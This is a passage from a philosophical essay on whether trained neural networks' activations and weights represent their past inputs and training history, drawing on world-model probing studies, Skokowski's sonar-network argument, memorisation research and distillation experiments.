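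These results support decoding but not the other two claims. The researchers did not alter the activations to see whether the predictions changed to match, and they say they did not directly test whether the network uses the belief states for updating. They also did not test whether the network discards the input history. The fractal takes up two of the 64 dimensions, and the others could still distinguish sequences that lead to the same belief state.

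### Different routes to the same intersection

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether networks treat such sequences alike in their outputs. They trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of turns, and the network had to predict the next turn. If two routes reach the same intersection with the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. The compression test checks whether the network's predictions reflect this:

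1. Choose an intersection and a destination, and two different routes of equal length to the intersection.
2. Generate 30 continuations from the network after the first route, using only turns with a probability above 1%.
3. Check that all those turns also have a probability above 1% after the second route. If any one does not, the pair fails.

A separate distinction test checks whether the network allows different continuations after routes that lead to different places.

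| Rides used in training | Intersection decoded | Compression test | Distinction test (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest routes with noise | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The networks' top predictions were almost all legal turns, and a linear probe could usually read the current intersection from the last layer. But the networks often produced different outputs for two routes to the same place. This requires different activations, so for these pairs the networks had not fully discarded the route.

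This also made them less reliable on unfamiliar rides. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, the share of the shortest-route network's routes that were valid fell from 99% to 66%.

Vafa and colleagues gave both tests to two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games passed the compression test 98% of the time, compared with 0% for the version trained on championship games. Part of the reason may be that earlier moves help predict what human players will do. A weak opening suggests a weak player, who may later choose different moves from the same board than a strong player would, so the condition that matters would include the players as well as the board. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the championship version also produced many invalid games when random legal moves replaced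 a few of its own.

The compression test is very strict. If a network wrongly rejects one turn in 2,000 after the second route, and its errors are independent, it would pass a test of 30 continuations of 50 turns each only about 47% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues checked just the next turn, the random-walk network always passed.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute the conclusion that this network lacks a coherent map. They examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, 94 of which had failed. In every pair, the activations after both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection. They then kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, which lengthened the continuations. The compression test score fell from 98% to 17%, but the activations after both routes still decoded to the correct intersection in 99.8% of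 cases.

Their explanation is that the network encodes 4,516 intersections as overlapping patterns of activation. When a ride has been long and the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and signals for other intersections can interfere with it. The network then makes an illegal turn even though its map is good. To show that the network uses this map, they changed its encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn led to the destination in at least one trial.

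This is a convincing explanation of many of the failures, but the 146 pairs come from the random-walk network, which had done best on Vafa and colleagues' tests. The results also don't show that the network discards the route. Decoding the same intersection after both routes shows only that the resulting internal states agree in one respect, and the signal for the current intersection was weaker after a less predictable route. The network also computed its position partly from its activations for several earlier positions. Erasing those activations made the current intersection harder to decode, but erasing the past turns did not.

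Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained small transformers to navigate maps with 100 locations, then measured how similar the final-layer activations were for routes with the same destination and the same next position. On a scale where 1 means that the activations point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated, the average similarity was 0.29 on random maps and 0.22 on street maps, compared with 0.03 or less for a baseline. Training the networks to predict four steps ahead raised these figures to 0.44 and 0.32. The low similarity could partly reflect differences in current position, since the routes in a pair may have been in different places before reaching the same next position.

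Zhong and colleagues also show that a model can merge histories that should stay separate. In a toy model with two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E, training to predict two steps ahead also strengthened a direct link from A to D, a step that neither path contains. Both C and D lead to E, so the training partly blurred the difference between them.

| Study | Decoding | Use | Discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
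| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Nanda and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, the latest flips remain |
| Shai and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Vafa and colleagues | Yes | Not tested directly | Outputs often depend on the route, but rarely for random Othello games |
| Beckmann and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, the network reads earlier positions |
| Zhong and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Probably only in part |

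### What a remaining trace of the route represents

A researcher might be able to decode the texture of a maze's walls from a rat's brain, even if the texture has nothing to do with finding the food. Baker and colleagues use this example to show that information can be easy to decode without being useful. A trace of the route might likewise be decodable but unused.

On most theories of content, such a residue would, like tree rings, carry information without representing anything. *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (Wu, 2026), for example, defines a state's content by the answers the system itself gives, not by what an outside observer could decode.

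We can check whether a trace is a residue by changing it and seeing whether the predictions change, but the effect may appear only later in the sequence. In chess, a king that has moved can no longer castle, even if it has returned to its original square. Suppose two games reach the same arrangement of pieces, but the king has moved in only one of them. While a bishop stands between the king and the rook, castling is illegal in both games, so the trace of the king's move makes no difference to which moves are legal. Once the bishop moves away, the trace matters, because castling can be legal only in the game where the king has not moved. *Chess-World-Model* accordingly treats castling rights as part of the current state that a network has to predict.

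A trace of past inputs may affect a model's predictions without having content. In Beckmann and colleagues' taxi network, an unpredictable route weakens the signal for the current intersection and makes an illegal turn more likely. But there is no sign that the network uses this weakness as information about the route, and it would do better if the signal were not weakened.

The activations for the taxi's earlier positions are a better candidate for historical content. When the network first computes the activations for a position, they plausibly represent where the taxi is now. A few turns later, the network uses the same activations to compute the taxi's new position, and for that purpose they are correct if the taxi was there earlier. If content depends on the consumer, they now represent the past, much as the methylation level in a bacterium may represent an earlier concentration. But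 that past is part of the current ride, not the rides in the training data that shaped the weights.

In other cases, it is hard to tell content about the past from content about the present. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's code for "this square is empty" is close to the opposite of its code for "someone has played on this square". Discs never leave the board in Othello, so a square is occupied exactly when someone has played on it, except for the four central squares, which start with discs on them. Theories based on use favour the present content, because the disc now on a square is what makes a move there illegal.

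Variants of Othello could provide a better test. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of games on the same board with different rules about what a move does, so the same moves can produce different positions. If a network learned several of these games, a state that represented the position would then differ from game to game, while a state that recorded only the moves would not.

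## The argument that learned connections carry content about their learning history

The taxi network's activations can concern earlier parts of the current ride, but only its weights link it to the rides in its training data. Skokowski argues that weights have content of their own, and that this content concerns the events that produced them. His 1996 argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A learning history of type *H* causes weights of type *W*.
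2. Weights of type *W* occur only if a history of type *H* has occurred.
3. If A causes B, and B occurs only if A occurs, then B carries information about A.
4. Therefore, weights of type *W* carry information about histories of type *H*.

The third premise is the definition of information that Skokowski illustrated with the camera and the chair. He doesn't defend it against other definitions, but assumes it to see what follows from it. The camera carried information about the present, whereas *W* would carry information about events that ended when training did. Skokowski calls this "informational content", a phrase that covers both carrying information and representing, so getting from his conclusion to historical content requires a further step.

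### The sonar network

Skokowski's example is a network that Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1988. It learned to use sonar echoes to distinguish a metal cylinder, which stood in for a mine, from roughly cylindrical rocks. According to *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the description that accompanies the data, there were 111 echoes from the cylinder and 97 from rocks, taken from various angles. Each echo is a list of 60 numbers between 0 and 1, which give the energy in different frequency bands. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Connectionist Bench (Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks)* explains that the numbers for higher frequencies come from later in the echo because the sonar pulse was a chirp that rose in pitch.

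The network had 60 input units, one for each number, and two output units, one for "cylinder" and one for "rock". Most versions had a layer of 2 to 24 hidden units in between. The weights started at random values between −0.3 and 0.3, and Gorman and Sejnowski trained them by backpropagation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes this method, in which a program compares the network's output with the right answer and changes every weight slightly to reduce the difference. The network went through its training echoes 300 times.

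Gorman and Sejnowski first divided the 208 echoes at random, using 192 for training and 16 for testing, and repeated this until every echo had been in a test set. The results were uneven, presumably because some training sets had too few echoes from certain angles. They then grouped similar echoes into clusters and divided each cluster between a training set and a test set, each with 104 echoes.

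| Hidden units | New echoes correct, random division | New echoes correct, balanced division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 81.9% | 85.7% |
| 12 | 84.7% | 90.4% |
| 24 | 84.5% | 89.2% |

For comparison, three trained people got between 88% and 97% right, although they may have used details of the sound that the 60 numbers leave out.

### Why H and W have to be types

Skokowski points out that if Gorman and Sejnowski had presented the rock and mine signals in a different order, the network would have learned the task with similar accuracy, though some of the weights might have been different. The network therefore didn't need a particular series of events to learn the task or a particular set of weights to perform it. This is why he treats *H* and *W* as types. Any successful course of training of the right kind produces some set of weights that can perform the task.

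*W* has to cover a great many sets of weights. Different random starting values lead to different final weights, yet in ten runs with 12 hidden units and balanced data, accuracy on new echoes had a standard deviation of only 1.8 percentage points. We can also swap any two hidden units, along with their connections, without changing the network's answers. With 12 hidden units, these swaps alone allow 479,001,600 arrangements of the same weights.

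Treating *W* as a type limits the information it can carry. Two training runs that differ only in order both lead to *W*, so by the same-state test, *W* doesn't distinguish them. It could carry the information that some history of type *H* occurred, but not which one. A particular set of weights might retain more, but Skokowski's argument doesn't depend on that. Some training events may also leave no trace. Gorman and Sejnowski treated any error below 0.2 as zero, so an echo the network already classified well enough did not change the weights.

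*H* is harder to specify. "Many labelled echoes" is too broad, since the networks with hidden units did better on new echoes after training on 104 balanced ones than on 192 chosen at random. Skokowski defines a learning history as the events that make up successful learning of a task. This makes the first premise hard to refute but almost uninformative, because a series of echoes that failed to produce *W* would not count as *H*. To make the premise informative, we would have to describe *H* without mentioning its success, for instance as 300 passes through labelled echoes from a good range of angles.

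### Stable connections and implicit belief

Skokowski's larger aim is to explain implicit beliefs. *Philosophy Colloquium* (2004), a listener's brief notes on one of his talks, mentions a boy and a bike in connection with behaviour that depends on something the usual explanation by beliefs and desires leaves out. Presumably the idea is that a boy's desire to get to school and his belief that cycling is the quickest way don't explain how he stays upright, which depends on what he learned by practising, such as which way to steer when the bike starts to tip. He probably couldn't say what he learned, and he doesn't think about it when he decides to ride.

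On Skokowski's account, learning installs a structure *W* that lets a perceptual state *F* cause a movement *M*. Eyelid conditioning in humans and rabbits is an example. A rabbit hears a tone just before a puff of air hits its eye, and after enough pairings it blinks at the tone alone. Here *F* is the rabbit's response to the tone, *M* is the blink, *W* is the set of changed connections between them, and the learning history *H* is the series of pairings.

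Skokowski appeals to long-term potentiation as the mechanism, a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after the neurons on both sides have been active together. Hebbian learning in artificial networks is similar, since it strengthens the weights between units that are active together. Long-term potentiation is a more plausible mechanism for the rabbit than backpropagation because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is far from clear that brains have the reverse connections backpropagation would need.

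Skokowski also says that *W* becomes a stable, permanent part of the agent. Because *W* is the same whether or not a tone is sounding, it can't carry information about the current tone. It can only carry information about something that stays the same from one tone to the next. The past pairings meet this condition, but so does any lasting feature of the rabbit's surroundings, such as a regular link between tones and puffs. The stability of *W* therefore rules out indicator content about the current tone, but it doesn't show that the content is about the past.

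*Structural Content* calls the content of such states their "environmental reasons", which the 1996 paper identifies with the learning history. The agent never uses this content in practical reasoning, but the content helps explain the agent's behaviour. The physical state that carries it helps cause that behaviour, together with the agent's current beliefs and desires. For example, the earlier puffs can explain why the rabbit blinks even if the rabbit doesn't think back to them.

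We can ask whether a state like this is enough like a belief to be called one. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief*, people typically act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true, and they treat what they believe as true when they reason. *W* doesn't play this second role in reasoning, but an implicit belief may not have to.

The connection with desires is a bigger problem for historical content. Suppose *W* means that puffs followed tones in the past. This would still be true if the experimenter had switched off the air supply, but blinking protects the rabbit's eye only if a puff is coming now. A belief that puffs follow tones would explain the blink directly, whereas a belief about past puffs would explain it only if the rabbit also assumed that the pattern would continue. Skokowski could say that *W* contributes only the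 belief about the past and that something else in the rabbit supplies the assumption, but it is hard to see what that would be in so simple a case.

### The argument from large numbers

Skokowski supports the second premise, that *W* occurs only if *H* has occurred, by arguing that the odds against finding a network in a particular recognition state are very large. In notes on his talk, the listener puts this more simply, writing that if a network computes the function, it has learned. Skokowski adds that because the human brain is much more complicated than most networks, a brain structure that connects perceptual states to non-reflex movements is even more likely to have come from learning.

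Skokowski's argument has to be about the type of weights that can do the task, rather than one exact set of values. It requires that random weights be very unlikely to do the task at all. The sonar network with 12 hidden units has 744 weights, not counting the units' thresholds, and any exact set of values for them is extremely improbable, including the random values before training. Every exact order of a shuffled pack of cards is improbable in the same way.

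A network with four inputs, each on or off, can receive 16 patterns. A network that answers yes or no to each pattern could compute any of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 functions. If random weights were equally likely to produce each function, they would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing the required one. With ten inputs there are 1,024 patterns and 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸.

This measures how often chance produces *W*, but the premise is about the probability that a network with *W* has been trained. That probability also depends on how many trained networks there are. For example, a laboratory might have 100 networks that have learned a four-input task and 10,000 that still have random weights. The table shows how the probability changes with what we count as success and how random weights behave.

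| What counts as doing the task | Chance for one random network | Expected random successes | Probability that a successful network was trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact function, with all functions equally likely | 1 in 65,536 | 0.15 | 99.8% |
| The right answer to 12 given patterns, with all functions equally likely | 1 in 4,096 | 2.4 | 98% |
| At least 14 right answers out of 16, with all functions equally likely | 1 in 478 | 21 | 83% |
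| Detecting whether any input is on, with a single random unit | 1 in 16 | 625 | 14% |

The 12 given patterns stand for a training set that leaves out four of the 16. A network can answer those four in any way, so 16 functions count as success. *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Network* (1988) makes the general point that many concepts are usually consistent with the same training set. Allowing up to two mistakes is also realistic, since even the best sonar networks got about one new echo in ten wrong. In the small example, 137 functions meet this standard.

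The last row drops the assumption that all functions are equally likely. Suppose the whole network is a single unit with four inputs that switches on when their weighted sum is above 0, and each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. The unit detects whether any input is on only if all four weights are positive, which has a 1 in 16 chance. With ten inputs the chance is 1 in 1,024, far higher than 1 in 10³⁰⁸. Random weights can therefore produce some simple functions far more often than they would if all functions were equally likely.

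A network without hidden units can't detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. But *Learning Internal Representations* notes that it can if we add a third input that comes on whenever the other two are both on. If each weight is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and the threshold is 0, the extra input raises the chance that random weights will compute this function from zero to 1 in 48. The odds depend on how we build the network and present the task, as well as on how many functions there are.

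The sonar task is difficult enough that Skokowski's argument probably works against the possibility that a random network succeeds by chance. If a random network guessed independently, with even odds, on each of the 104 balanced test echoes, the probability of getting at least 94 right would be about 1 in 7 × 10¹⁷. The true probability is probably higher, because a random network tends to give similar answers to similar echoes, and similar echoes often come from the same kind of object. Simply giving each new echo the label of its nearest neighbour was right 82.7% of the time. But networks without hidden units reached only 73.1% on the balanced test even after training, so it would be very surprising if random weights often reached 90%.

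The argument is weaker when extended to brains. A brain's complexity makes it less likely that chance would produce a useful connection, but this doesn't rule out selection, since genes and development also guide how brains are wired. A spider can build its first web without practice, even though web-building involves much more than a simple reflex. Artificial networks can also get useful connections without individual learning, as the block-catching networks of Marstaller and colleagues did through 10,000 generations of selection.

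### Copied and hand-set weights

Copying is an even easier way to get *W* without training. Suppose someone in the laboratory adds 300 networks with weights copied from a file. By the first row's standard of success, only about a quarter of the networks that do the task would then have learned it. The odds against a random network doing the task would still be about 65,536 to 1, but they would no longer be relevant to most of the networks that succeed.

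Skokowski has a fairly good answer to this. If the file came from a trained network, a history of type *H* did occur and indirectly caused the copied weights. A photocopy of a diary can carry information about the writer's holiday in the same way. But the copied network was never trained itself, so *H* is not its own learning history. This makes the link with implicit belief less natural, because the environmental reasons for the network's behaviour would come from events that happened to something else. It is even less clear which events belong to *H* if a network learns the task from another network's answers instead of from labelled echoes.

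Weights set by hand are a clearer counterexample. A designer can work out weights for the logical "and" from its definition, without any network having learned the task from examples. The designer may have learned logic, but that is hardly a training history of type *H*. Hand-set weights are also a more realistic counterexample than a duplicate formed by chance, such as Swampman.

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) opens with a similar case from conventional programming. The designer of a chess program said that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description helped predict the rival's play, because opponents could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. But nothing in the program explicitly stated that it should bring its queen out early. If programmers wrote all of its rules by hand, this tendency would have no learning history to be about.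 The designer attributed content about what to do in a game, and could do this without knowing how the program came to play that way.

For the sonar task, nobody could easily work out 744 suitable weights by hand, so the second premise may be true in practice. But its truth would then depend on the limits of engineering. If someone later found a way to calculate the weights from the physics of sound, networks of type *W* could occur without *H*. On the strict definition, even the networks trained in the 1980s would then carry no information about *H*, although neither they nor their pasts had changed.

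Skokowski could exclude hand-set weights as Dretske excluded the prankster who interferes with a voltmeter, but this is less plausible here because copying and setting weights are normal ways to make a network. He would do better to give up "only if" and say that *W* raises the probability of *H*. Training produced about 1% of all the networks in the enlarged laboratory, but about 25% of those that do the task. On Scarantino's measure, this increase is about 4.7 bits of information. It supports a weaker version of Skokowski's conclusion, that *W* is good but fallible evidence of a learning history.

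### From information to representation

Training can leave visible traces in weights. In an abstract for a meeting of the Acoustical Society of America (ASA 1993), Fred DeMetz and Lowell Brooks describe training networks on simulated target signals and noise. They plotted the weights between the input and hidden units as contour maps and found that features of the weights developed in a way clearly related to the signals. This gives some support to the claim that weights carry information about training, but, as with tree rings, it shows only what an observer can learn from them.

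An implicit belief seems to require more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view on which someone who believes something typically has a representation with the same content as the belief. On that view, *W* would have to represent *H*, and the usual test is whether *W* could misrepresent *H*. If *W* occurs only when *H* has occurred, *W* can never be wrong about *H*. On the weaker version, *W* can occur without *H*, but that isn't enough to make *W* a mistake. If a network with hand-set weights classified every echo correctly, we would have no reason to say that its weights were in error because nobody had trained them. A network that calls a rock a mine is clearly in error, but about the object and not the training.

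The way the network uses *W* leads to the same result. The weights turn an echo into an answer, and they do this successfully if they suit the echoes the network receives now, whether they came from training, copying or careful design. It is therefore hard to see why *W* should represent *H* on theories such as Millikan's and Shea's.

It is also unclear which part of the history *W* would represent, because the causal chain problem that arose for dogs and retinal patterns arises for past events too. *Structural Content* describes the environmental reasons as determinate content, but training involved mines and rocks, the echoes they produced, and lists of numbers with labels. If someone had typed in the same numbers and labels without putting any object in the water, the same training procedure from the same starting weights would have produced the same result.

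Skokowski might reply that *H* explains why *F* causes *M*, which makes it a structuring cause in Dretske's sense. It does, but what explains a structure need not be its content. Dretske's account also requires that learning recruit a state because the state already indicates something, as the rabbit's response to the tone did before any puffs. *W* did not exist until training produced it, so training could not have recruited it for indicating *H*.

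He would do better to appeal to the learning mechanism. On Millikan's view, a learned state can derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. If natural selection favoured the rabbit's learning mechanism because it records which events have followed which, then *W* could have the function of matching the past pairings. This would give *W* historical content and allow it to be false, as it would be if a drug strengthened the same synapses without any pairings.

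The reply still needs a consumer that uses *W* as a record, and later learning could play this role. Suppose a connection has a weight *w* equal to the proportion of tones so far that a puff has followed. After the *n*th tone, the rabbit's brain updates it by the rule

*w*_new = *w*_old + (*x* − *w*_old)/*n*,

where *x* is 1 if a puff followed the tone and 0 if not. If puffs followed six of the first nine tones, *w* is about 0.67, and another puff after the tenth tone raises it to 0.7. But if a drug had pushed *w* up to 0.9 beforehand, the same rule would give 0.91, which is wrong as a summary of the ten tones. The update gives the right proportion only if the old weight correctly summarises the earlier tones, much as the comparison in a bacterium depends on whether its methylation level matches the recent concentration.

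This is the best case for historical content in weights, but it doesn't fit the sonar network very well. Gorman and Sejnowski used a fixed learning rate and no momentum, which would have added part of each weight change to the next. Each change depended on the current weights and the errors they produced, and it could reduce those errors whether or not the weights correctly summarised the past.

Even in the rabbit's case, *w* could instead be an estimate of how likely a puff is after the next tone. If the true chance were 0.9, the drug would have made *w* a worse record but a better estimate, and the rabbit would be better prepared for the next tone. Someone who defends a theory based on use would then have to decide whether accurate updating or well-timed blinking matters more to what *w* represents. If the rabbit keeps track of past pairings only so that it can blink at the right time,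 it seems more natural to treat *w* as an estimate.

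## What trained networks measurably retain of their training

The rabbit's connection strength *w* retained only one fact about its past: the proportion of tones that were followed by a puff. Nobody can work out from the learning rule what the weights of a large network retain, so researchers have to measure it. They have looked for traces of particular examples, of the order in which things were learned, and of the training as a whole. Such a trace shows that the information is present, but the network may be unable to use it, or may use it, but not as information about the past.

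### Particular examples

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Carlini, Lee and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that models can reproduce passages of their training data word for word. This happens more when the model is larger, when the passage appeared more often in training, and when the prompt contains a longer piece of the passage.

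Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, argue that reproducing a passage doesn't prove that a model has memorised it. A model that gives the right value for 2¹⁰⁰ may have calculated it. They therefore separate what a model retains about its particular training data from what it has learned about the source of the data in general. If *W* is the weights, *X* the training data and *G* the process that generated the data, the amount of "unintended memorization" is

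*I*(*W*; *X* | *G*) = *H*(*X* | *G*) − *H*(*X* | *G*, *W*),

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty about *X*. This is the same quantity that measured what the leaky integrator retained, with the weights as the state and the training data as the past inputs.

In practice, memorisation can be estimated by compression. If a model gives a passage the probability *p*, a program can use the model to compress the passage to about −log₂ *p* bits. Suppose a reference model, which stands in for *G*, compresses a sentence to 100 bits and the trained model compresses it to 70. By this estimate, the trained model has memorised 30 bits of the sentence.

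To measure how much a model can hold, the researchers trained small transformers on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 704 bits. As the researchers added sequences, the amount the models retained levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (parameters are the weights and other numbers that training adjusts). At that rate, a model with a million parameters could store about 5,100 of these sequences.

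With ordinary text, by contrast, once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model retained less about particular passages and became better at predicting new ones. With enough data and no duplicates, models reproduced training passages no more often than passages they had not been trained on. The researchers also tried to identify training passages by checking which passages a model predicted best. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.96 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 19 million sequences, but only 0.55 for one of the same size trained on 171 million.

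Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens. If the limit of 3.6 bits per parameter applies to models of that size, the model can hold about one bit for every 500 tokens. Most passages can therefore leave hardly any separate trace, although the work of Carlini and colleagues suggests that often-repeated passages leave much more.

A network uses the text it has memorised, because that text changes its predictions. But suppose many copies of a poem in the training data had the same misprint, and the model predicts the misprint when someone types the preceding line. The prediction is right if the person is copying the misprinted edition and wrong if they are copying a correct one. The misprint was in the training data either way, so content such as "this word came next in training" would be true in both cases and couldn't explain why only one prediction succeeds.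 The prediction seems to be about how the present text continues.

### The order of learning

Early evidence suggested that the order of training leaves little trace. *Pythia* (2023) describes a family of language models whose training order is public. The paper predicted that models would memorise more of what they met late in training. Instead, the memorised passages were spread through the training data much as if every passage had the same chance of being memorised, regardless of when it appeared.

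Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a trace in the same models with a more sensitive test, meant to help a developer show that someone else's model derives from hers. The developer checks whether the other model tends to assign higher probability to examples that came later in her training run. If she shuffled her data before training and the other model is independent of hers, there should be no such tendency.

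The researchers applied the test to more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from the Pythia and OLMo families. In all but six cases, a correlation as strong as the one they found would arise by chance at most about once in 100 million times. As a control, they compared two Pythia models of the same size that had trained on their data in independent orders. One model's training order correlated with its own probabilities but had almost no correlation with the other model's probabilities.

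The two results are compatible because *Pythia* counted only passages that a model reproduced exactly, whereas Kuditipudi and colleagues could add up tiny differences in probability over many examples. In their data, single examples were noisy and the trend appeared only across many of them, so their strong statistical evidence doesn't imply a large effect on any one example.

They also ran something close to a same-state test on whole networks. They repeated the last part of a model's training, such as the final 1%, with the same examples in a different order. The original model assigned its own text a higher probability than the retrained copies did, so a few hundred tokens were enough to tell whether a text came from the original or was independent of it. Two training runs that would both count as Skokowski's *H* can therefore leave detectably different weights.

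The developer needs a list of her training examples to read this trace, and the network has no such list. The order of the examples slightly affects the network's predictions, much as an unpredictable route weakened the taxi network's signal for the current intersection. But there is no sign that the network uses this effect to tell when it learned something.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, looked for a trace of training order in activations:

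1. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with an invented one, so that a question might ask when "xyzab" was born.
2. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on one group after another.
3. They asked the finished model a new kind of question about each invented name, such as what the name means, and recorded its activations.
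4. They trained linear probes to tell names in the first group from names in the last, and tested the probes on names that they had not used to train them.

The probes were right more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The average activations for the six groups lay roughly along a line in the order of training. Probes did no better than chance if the model had learned all the groups mixed together from the start. Comparisons between names from different groups with similar activation magnitudes or similar model confidence showed that differences in magnitude and confidence explained little of the result.

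It is less clear what the trace represents. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier group again, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the line, so the position doesn't record when a name first appeared in training. Training on one group for 15 passes instead of five also moved that group toward the same end. After 30 more passes on all the groups mixed together, which made every group equally recent, the probes' accuracy fell to about 63% but stayed above chance. The position therefore seems to reflect some mixture of how recently, how much and in what order the model learned about a name.

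The trace was also much weaker for individual training examples. When each person appeared in two training stages with different questions in each, probes could identify which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and further mixed training removed even this weak trace.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then tested whether the model itself could use the information. They took a model that had learned two groups in turn and trained it to answer which stage a name came from. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the names left out of this extra training. They don't claim that models use the information in ordinary operation.

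After the extra training, the trace is a good candidate for content about the past. The answer "stage one" is correct only if the model learned the name in stage one, and the model gets about a fifth of the names wrong. The extra training rewarded naming the right stage, so on theories that base content on learned functions, the internal states behind the answer plausibly represent the stage. They might instead represent how familiar the name is, because familiarity and stage went together during the extra training, just as dogs and animals about to chase went together for the kitten. Nothing is known to have used the trace this way before the extra training, so it was probably a residue then.

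### Facts about training in the weights themselves

Activations are only indirect evidence of what weights retain. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that treats the weights of trained networks as data. Researchers in this field train other networks to predict properties of a network from its weights, such as its accuracy and training settings.

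One difficulty is that many sets of weights compute the same function, as the sonar network's interchangeable hidden units showed. Han and colleagues give another example from networks that rescale each unit's input to a standard range. If we double all the weights going into such a unit, the rescaling cancels the change. An observer could learn something about training from the size of those weights, even though it doesn't affect what the network does with an input.

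Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained 16,000 small image-recognition networks with randomly chosen settings. Each learned from one of five sets of images, such as handwritten digits or items of clothing. The researchers then trained other networks that could identify, from the weights, the image set, the training method and the way of choosing the starting weights fairly accurately. These networks did badly on batch size, the number of images processed between weight changes. They often did much better than guessing even with only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network.

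In these small samples, the method for choosing the starting weights was the easiest fact to recover, and the image set was generally harder. This matters for Skokowski's account because the network did not learn from its starting weights. If carrying information about the past were enough for historical content, the weights would be at least as much about their random starting values as about the images.

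A newer method recovers the proportions of different kinds of training data. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, used two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, and fine-tuned them on mixtures of up to ten kinds of text, such as different news topics. They then tried to recover each mixture from the weights before fine-tuning, *θ*₀, and after it, *θ*₁:

1. They constructed intermediate weights (1 − *α*)*θ*₀ + *αθ*₁, with *α* between 0 and 1, to stand in for the unknown path that training took.
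2. At each of these points, they calculated how far training on a sample text would push the weights towards *θ*₁.
3. They averaged the results for each kind of text. A kind that pushes strongly in the right direction probably made up more of the training data.
4. They converted the averages into proportions, either with a fixed formula or with a small network trained on mixtures they had made themselves.

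The table gives the average error in each proportion, so an error of 0.05 means an estimate was typically five percentage points too high or too low.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal proportions | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Judging whether each sample text was in the training data | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with a fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with a trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

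Compared with guessing equal proportions, WARP reduces error by about 70% for BERT but only about a third for GPT-2. It also needs sample texts of the right kinds and a copy of the weights from before fine-tuning. The information it recovers depends on both sets of weights. The finished network has only *θ*₁, so an outside observer has to compare the two.

Working backwards from a model's weights also doesn't always recover the original training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the weights before and after fine-tuning to search a large collection of public text for data that could stand in for the original. On a news classification task, a model trained on the text they selected reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly selected text and 88% for expert data. The method works even when the collection contains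 none of the original training data, which makes it useful for building a similar model but also shows that quite different texts can push the weights in similar directions.

### Traits that pass from one network to another

In distillation, a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher network. The student's structure can come to reflect the teacher even if the student was never exposed to whatever shaped the teacher.

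One example is the effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and repeats it. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. In some cases, the student then says "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal, although its training data never mentioned cats.

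Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student learns. LoRA, a common and cheap method of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights *W*₀ as they are and adds a correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*.

Here training adjusts only the small matrices *B* and *A*. The fixed setting *α* scales the correction, and the rank *r* limits how many independent directions it can have. The table shows how often a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves when asked about its preferences. The student was one of Alibaba's Qwen models, trained with its usual system prompt, which tells it that it is Qwen. Without fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time.

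| Opening instruction in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1.0% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 16.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |

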